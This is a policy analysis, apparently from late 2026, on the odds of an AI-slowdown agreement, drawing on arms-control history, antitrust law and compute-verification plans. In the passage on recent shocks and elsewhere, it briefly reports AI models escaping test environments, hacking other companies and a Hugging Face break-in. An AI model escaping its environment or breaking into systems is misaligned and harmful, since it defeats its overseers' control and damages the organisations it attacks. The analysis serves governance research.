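The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, with almost no warning, and within two months it had set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States tested underground two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed, but needed almost eight months to begin a new series in the atmosphere. A company that joins an informal pause could similarly fall behind if a rival secretly prepares to restart.

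In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, but they still couldn't agree on inspections to check for underground tests. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. That summer the negotiators stopped trying to ban underground tests and quickly agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, because each side could detect those without entering the other's territory. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries went on testing underground for decades. France and China didn't sign, and they tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

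Scientists first warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed a general agreement to protect it, and two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. A few large companies made most CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, had come to support international limits. The protocol's first version required rich countries to cut their use of CFCs by only half by the end of the century. Governments later tightened it to a nearly complete ban.

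New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Its negotiators took a year, but they could reuse definitions and inspection methods from the first START treaty, which had taken nine years to negotiate. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The interim Iran deal may be the best model for extending a pause. The International Atomic Energy Agency called on Iran to suspend uranium enrichment in 2003. Ten years later, after secret talks with the United States and the election of a new president, Iran agreed to freeze the most worrying parts of its nuclear programme in return for limited relief from sanctions. The freeze was meant to last six months, but the parties renewed it several times, and it lasted two years while they negotiated and prepared a full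 agreement.

The full deal was less durable. The United States withdrew in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Even good verification of a rival's compliance can't stop a new president from abandoning a deal.

All seven agreements lasted about two years or more, and four lasted more than ten. So a company that needs a two-year extension should probably worry more about getting an agreement in time than about it collapsing early. For a ten-year slowdown, collapse is a much bigger danger. Most of the seven are also famous successes, and an agreement can stay in force on paper while one side cheats.

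### Two attempts that failed

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. This proposal, the Baruch Plan, included inspections and penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to the inspections and the loss of its veto.

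A United Nations commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet consent. Talks continued without success until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Soviet leaders had good reason to suspect that the plan would keep them behind. Rivals will have much the same suspicion of a leading AI company that asks them to freeze before it gives up any of its advantage.

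The Biological Weapons Convention was easier to agree on because it had no inspection system. It came into force in 1975, and Imperiale and Casadevall report no documented case since then of one country attacking another with a biological agent. But the Soviet Union, which had helped to write the treaty, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after joining, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992.

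Governments negotiated for six and a half years, from 1995 to 2001, over adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the inspections would miss cheating and put national security and business secrets at risk.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating without leaving the inspected country vulnerable. For some weapons, no level of inspection does both. Most Cold War agreements therefore covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The limits on battleships likewise worked because spies could check them. Before the 2003 Iraq War, by contrast, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow its government.

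### What studies of many negotiations have found

These cases are too few and too famous to show how long negotiations usually take. Larger studies help, although the best ones are about trade.

*Choosing not to conclude* (Konken, 2021) covers 68 attempts by the United States and Canada to negotiate trade agreements between 1980 and 2020, of which 46% failed. The median negotiation lasted 18 months. Failed talks averaged 37 months, while those that had succeeded or were still under way averaged 22. Talks that failed usually broke down before there was a finished deal for legislators to reject, and often after a new leader took office. A long negotiation is therefore not necessarily getting closer to a deal, so a company should decide in advance when its researchers will return to research.

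Trade negotiations tend to take longer when more parties are involved. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 concluded trade agreements, which took 28 months to negotiate on average. In their statistical model, doubling the number of parties reduces the chance of finishing at any given time by 36%. If the countries come from different regions, the chance falls by half.

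World trade talks have also taken longer with more participants. In 1947, 23 countries finished a round in six months, but a round with 123 participants that began in 1986 took 91 months. A deal between two or three AI companies should be much quicker to reach than one that includes every country with a large data centre.

In a random sample of agreements on many subjects, those with no fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones, according to *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014). A pausing company might therefore save time by asking for a renewable six-month freeze instead of a permanent limit.

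Arms control treaties take about as long to negotiate as trade agreements. In *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) examined ten arms control treaties and interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts. Formal negotiations took from about one to eight years, with a median of two. Bennett chose the treaties partly because countries had joined and obeyed them, so the sample leaves out most failures.

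Treaties often take effect months or years after they are signed. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took only two months, but one of Bennett's other nine treaties has never come into force, and the rest took at least eight months. Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group, found that two copyright treaties took less than two years to negotiate and then more than five to take effect. The test moratorium and the interim Iran deal avoided this delay because they were political commitments rather than treaties, which also made them easier to abandon.

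### What the fast cases shared, and what AI has

The fastest agreements involved few parties. The nuclear test moratorium required only three governments, and the H5N1 pause required only the few laboratories doing that research. AI is fairly well placed for a fast agreement because a handful of American and Chinese companies train nearly all the strongest models, though a deal that left out the Chinese companies couldn't last long.

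Several of the agreements also followed a recent shock. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the danger of nuclear war clear, and that nothing comparable has since pushed the great powers towards arms control. The AI incidents of 2026, in which models escaped from test environments and hacked other companies, were alarming but much less frightening than the missile crisis. Even after a severe shock, an agreement may not come quickly enough. The test ban came nine months after the crisis, and the Montreal Protocol more than two years after the discovery of the ozone hole.

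Bennett found that work on an arms control treaty usually began years, sometimes decades, before formal negotiations. People wrote definitions and worked out ways to check compliance, then waited for political conditions to improve. Trust between governments helped but wasn't essential if the treaty served their interests. For AI, researchers have drafted at least one full treaty, and OpenAI has proposed a system of limits, but governments, unlike the New START negotiators, have no earlier agreement to build on.

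Most of the agreements that came quickly were easy to check, or left out whatever wasn't. AI has only part of this advantage, because an outsider can see a large data centre but can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Bennett considers this kind of technology harder to control because the same equipment has both harmless and dangerous uses.

In most of the cases where agreement came quickly, the parties also gave up little by stopping. Recombinant DNA had no practical use yet, according to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The nuclear powers had just finished their tests, and the naval treaty saved its members a lot of money. A long halt to frontier AI development would be far more expensive, because companies have invested enormous sums expecting better models. A pause of a few months would cost less,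 since companies could keep selling their existing models, as OpenAI did during its August pause.

AI in late 2026 therefore has the first advantage, at least for a short agreement, and the others only partly. Its position is better than in 2023, when no leading company had paused and campaigners had little evidence of models escaping control. But the 1963 talks were so short because governments had already argued through every detail and could drop the one part they couldn't check, a combination that AI lacks.

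### How much this record says about the odds

The seven agreements in the table and the two failures make nine attempts. In four of them, governments reached agreement within six months of starting the final talks, which suggests a 44% chance of agreement in that time. No attempt produced an agreement within six months of the first call for one.

Even if these nine cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 14% to 79% for the first figure, 44%, and from zero to 34% for the second. The sample is also skewed, because people remember famous treaties and forget appeals that went nowhere. The cases aren't independent either, because the test ban grew partly out of the moratorium, and the full Iran deal out of the interim one. The 44% figure is also too optimistic, because nobody knew in advance which talks would be the final ones.

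The trade studies allow a different estimate. In Konken's data, 54% of negotiations eventually succeeded, and Moser and Rose found that successful ones took 28 months on average. If these figures held, and successful negotiations had the same chance of finishing in each month they were still going, about 19% of them would finish within six months and 35% within 12. Multiplying by 54% gives any negotiation about a 10% chance of succeeding within six months and 19% within a year.

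This is only a rough guide, because trade negotiators seldom face an urgent danger and rarely ask a rival to give up a technology that could decide a war. It also applies only once negotiations have begun, because the studies don't count cases where governments refused to start them.

The record therefore doesn't support a single probability, but it does rule out some confident claims. A company that wants a comprehensive treaty in force within six months, but has no draft and no willing partner, should put its chances well below 10%. A short, renewable freeze among a few worried rivals is much more plausible if they already have a draft, and any estimate from 10% to 40% seems defensible. Most of the break-even chances calculated earlier for a two-year extension fall within that range, so reasonable people can read the same history and still disagree about whether to try.

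## What an agreement to slow AI would need now

If a company with a six-month lead paused in December 2026, there would be perhaps a one-in-four chance that its main American rivals would stop too, even briefly. The chance that the US government would order a slowdown within those six months is probably below 10%, and that of a freeze covering both the United States and China is probably below 5%. These figures are judgements rather than calculations, and a single frightening incident could raise all of them.

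The leading companies say they want to slow down together, but competition law may prohibit such an agreement. The US government could permit or order a slowdown fairly quickly, but the president opposes one. An agreement with China would also need ways for each side to check that the other is complying, which would take longer to build than most leads last.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to stop

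The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts normally condemn a deal between competitors to limit output, whatever the justification. With looser cooperation, such as shared technical standards, they weigh the benefits against the harm. Customers who win a case can collect three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for the worst offences.

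Safety isn't a reliable defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. AI companies that call their race dangerous are making a similar argument. They would probably do better with an agreement that resembles a safety standard, such as a test every model must pass before further training, than with a promise to stop for six months.

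A company can lawfully pause alone, and its rivals can follow if each decides independently. The legal risk begins when a company offers to stop if the others do. Anthropic came close to this when it wrote, in an essay quoted by Lawfare, that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against Valassis, a maker of advertising inserts, over an offer it made to a rival during a public earnings call. That case was about prices, and preventing a catastrophe is a much better motive, but a company's lawyers would still worry about making a similar offer to pause.

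In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company and its rivals must slow down. He promised outside evaluators access inside Anthropic and asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk agreed too, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

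Within about ten days, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Similar statements don't prove an agreement, but the suit gives chief executives a reason to avoid discussing a joint pause in public, where governments and investors could hear them.

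### What would make a joint pause legal

Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need a new antitrust exemption. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that policymakers already have the tools to protect cooperation on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce staged a debate on the question in November (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

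The main legal routes offer very different amounts of protection.

| Route | Who has to act | What it gives the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department | A statement that the department doesn't intend to sue, which doesn't bind customers or state governments |
| Registered joint research | The companies | Single instead of triple damages, though an agreement to stop research probably doesn't qualify |
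| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president or a delegated agency, with the Justice Department's approval | A defence against antitrust claims over actions the agreement covers |
| Order to each company | An agency with the legal power to give one | No agreement between rivals for anyone to challenge |
| New exemption | Congress and the president | Whatever protection the law grants |

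An official's informal request isn't enough, because government approval protects companies only if a law authorises it. The companies can still jointly ask the government for help, because American law protects such petitions. Fortune reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the July petition.

Some of these routes are fast. During the 2020 pandemic, the Justice Department promised to answer urgent requests for review letters within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The Defense Production Act route took longer. President Trump delegated the power to make voluntary agreements in March 2020, and the emergency agency's agreement on medical supplies took effect in August. A company could just about wait that long with a six-month lead, but not with a seven-week one.

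European competition law could still apply, and it explicitly covers agreements that limit technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that benefit consumers enough, but the companies would have to argue for one separately.

Every route except registration requires asking the US government for something, and registration fits a pause badly. The administration has been unsympathetic. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In October the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

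So if the pause spreads to rivals, it will most likely be without negotiation, because each sees the leader's evidence and decides to stop. Their pause would probably be short, because none of them could promise the others to stay stopped, and it would not include the Chinese companies.

### How fast Washington can act

The US government can act quickly against a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

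Both interventions restricted the use of a finished model, but neither stopped a company from training the next one, as a frontier pause would have to. The June executive order doesn't stop training either. It called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Early access might give officials evidence of danger, but only after training is over. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

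President Trump has repeatedly rejected a slowdown. In mid-September he said that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears of extinction to hoaxes, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Days later he announced a voluntary accord on AI concerns, signed by the leaders of six major American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He can therefore get the companies to sign an agreement within weeks of their asking for help, but he hasn't wanted a pause.

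Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. Hearings could help a pausing company quickly, because its researchers could present their evidence in public and rival executives would have to answer questions about it. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the newsletter Transformer, judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the election. Passing a law would still be much harder than holding hearings, because it would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

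Before the election, Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely until a major incident occurred. The election weakens this forecast for legislation, but not for anything the president would have to do voluntarily within six months.

US regulation might still be the best place to start. In an August interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo regretted that AI 2040 has almost no serious domestic regulation before its deal with China. He now thinks China is more likely to join a system that the United States has already begun applying to itself. After the Hugging Face break-in, he had also raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18%. That estimate has no six-month deadline, so the chance of a deal during a pause could still be very low.

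### What national security practitioners think

Officials below the president may be more receptive. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The respondents answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July, and 87% of them had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

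Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. Fifty-six people gave both a probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and the highest risk society should accept. For 61% of them, the probability was in the same range as their limit or a higher one. Yet only 32% leaned towards safety over speed, while 29% leaned the other way and 38% wanted a balance. Evidently, many people who think the risk is too high don't conclude that development should slow down.

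Among respondents, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. But when they rated ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, international coordination came last. 44% considered it effective, compared with at least 74% for testing and evaluation.

The organisers invited 350 people through professional contacts, so the sample may overrepresent people who already worry about AI. Everyone was based in the United States, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported the project. The survey closed before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and before the July petition, so opinions may have hardened since. Most importantly, the arms control question was about weapons, not stopping the training of commercial models. The survey shows that a pausing company could find informed listeners in Washington, but it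 doesn't show that they would support the company's request.

### What other governments have promised

The United States and China have at least agreed to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next meeting due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

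The day after the announcement, Trump said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI, because a leading country doesn't open its technology to a rival. A pausing company could use the channel to warn Beijing through the White House, but neither government has committed to limiting training.

China is voicing more concern about AI. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language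 on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay makes it easier for Chinese officials to discuss a slowdown without seeming to accept an American argument. But it is not binding, and the planned legislation may focus more on products within China than on the pace of research.

Britain wants an international agreement but controls few of the companies it would cover. It plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The Compact could require the disclosures and checks that a limit on training would depend on, but none of its planned topics is such a limit. Recent G20 summits have been held between September and December, so a company that paused now would probably have lost its lead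 by the 2027 summit.

Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Andy Burnham has put international principles ahead of a British AI bill. A British law requiring independent checks might have been a smaller but more definite step.

### How each side would check the other

A verified deal starts with chips, because developers need huge numbers of them to train a frontier model. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2040 scenario, explains its proposed method in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The governments would first control new chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them. Inspectors at the factories would check that the chips go only to licensed buyers.

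The governments would then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as whole power stations produce. Inspectors would trace the rest through manufacturers' sales records. AI 2040 estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips.

Sales records can be misleading, though. The investigative organisation C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 450 chips. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware and has owners who may have ties to China. At the same price, that could be about 150,000 chips. Ownership doesn't show where the chips are now, so inspectors would have to count them on site.

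Next, the governments move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Inspectors could presumably license the largest existing sites in place, which would be much quicker than moving all the chips.

The hardest step is checking what the chips are doing. Kokotajlo's proposal separates data centres that serve customers from those that do research and training. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering a customer's question requires far fewer. Slow connections between groups of chips would therefore make a customer site very inefficient for training. Inspectors wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations to check how the site was being used.

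Inspectors also need to know that the records companies publish about their research are true. One method is to rerun a random sample of the recorded work on trusted computers. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. This works only if the records are complete, so inspectors would also monitor network traffic and electricity use for signs of unrecorded work.

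According to Alexander, this technology would take one to two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. So the main obstacle is time rather than money. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a privacy-preserving system that governments could add to existing data centres. But the paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks engineers and policy specialists to point out mistakes.

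Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also considers some agreements workable and thinks early investment would make them easier to reach, but expects severe political difficulty with detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. So the arms control that most of the surveyed practitioners favour would be especially hard to check. A limit on training in large data centres should be easier.

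### How much the hidden chips matter

AI 2040 estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 advanced chips, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a tenfold cut in computing power might make AI research about three times slower.

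The secret project would then have 1/200 of the computing power used for open research. By Kokotajlo's rule, it would need more than 12 years to do what everyone else could do in one. If it had the full 1.5% of the world's chips, or three million, it would need only about five years. These figures leave out the time it might first need to automate its research, which would delay it further.

The estimate is therefore sensitive to how many chips stay hidden and how well the governments do their work. It also assumes the deal starts about a year before AI can automate coding. A frontier pause that begins just before a handoff comes later than that, when a secret project could start with much more capable systems. Stealing the paused model would help the project even more.

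Critics worry most about better algorithms. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one commenter expects researchers to publish a method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. The commenter wants governments to restrict the sharing of AI research, which is almost the opposite of Plan A's openness. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew the method, each could secretly run it.

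A third commenter would instead limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. This might gain 15 to 30 years, but it wouldn't remove the danger of a sudden discovery.

Ordinary computers are a smaller worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread across different places reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist secretly.

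For an extension of a year or two, hidden chips probably matter less than visible ones, because even the faster secret project in this calculation would need about five years. A rival could cheat much sooner by running forbidden training in a known data centre that nobody can yet inspect properly.

### A deal that could start before full verification

Scher and colleagues include a version of their treaty that starts from present conditions and builds up in stages. A pausing company could similarly propose a six-month, renewable freeze on the largest training runs, using checks that already exist. The table shows one possible version.

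| First-stage rule | How to check it now | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Each side lists its large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and sales records | Small sites and smuggled chips |
| Nobody starts a training run above an agreed size | Outside evaluators inside the companies, plus staff who report violations | Runs split into smaller parts or disguised as customer service |
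| Chip makers report every large sale | Comparison of the makers' and buyers' records | Chips that owners already have or later resell |
| Each side reports serious AI incidents | The US–China channel and each side's own intelligence | Incidents that a company hides or doesn't notice |

To verify compliance, American companies could begin with the evaluators Amodei has already promised to admit. The United States and China would at first have to rely more on satellites and their own intelligence to monitor each other. This would at least partly address Trump's objection to opening American AI to a rival, and the 1963 test ban worked the same way.

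A limit on the size of training runs would leave large gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the computing power of a model's initial training as a stand-in for danger, partly because researchers don't yet understand safety well enough to set a better limit. But companies also improve models through reinforcement learning, which uses much of its computing power to generate answers and so can look like ordinary customer use. They could also keep improving their algorithms. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a run of the same size would, after six months, match one that used about 1.7 times as much computing power today.

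A first-stage deal would also let companies keep using their existing models for AI research. Banning this would require inspectors to judge what thousands of AI agents were working on, which is probably too much for a deal that has to start within weeks. The companies could instead agree to let outside evaluators see how much of their research was done by AI, so that the next version of the deal could set a limit.

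The freeze would be most useful if it lasted long enough for engineers to build better checks. AI 2040 expects this to take one to two years, which would require one to three renewals. If each renewal had an 80% chance, the deal would have an 80% chance of lasting one year and a 51% chance of lasting two. Engineers could improve those odds by starting work before the deal begins, because each check they finished would give the governments more reason to renew.
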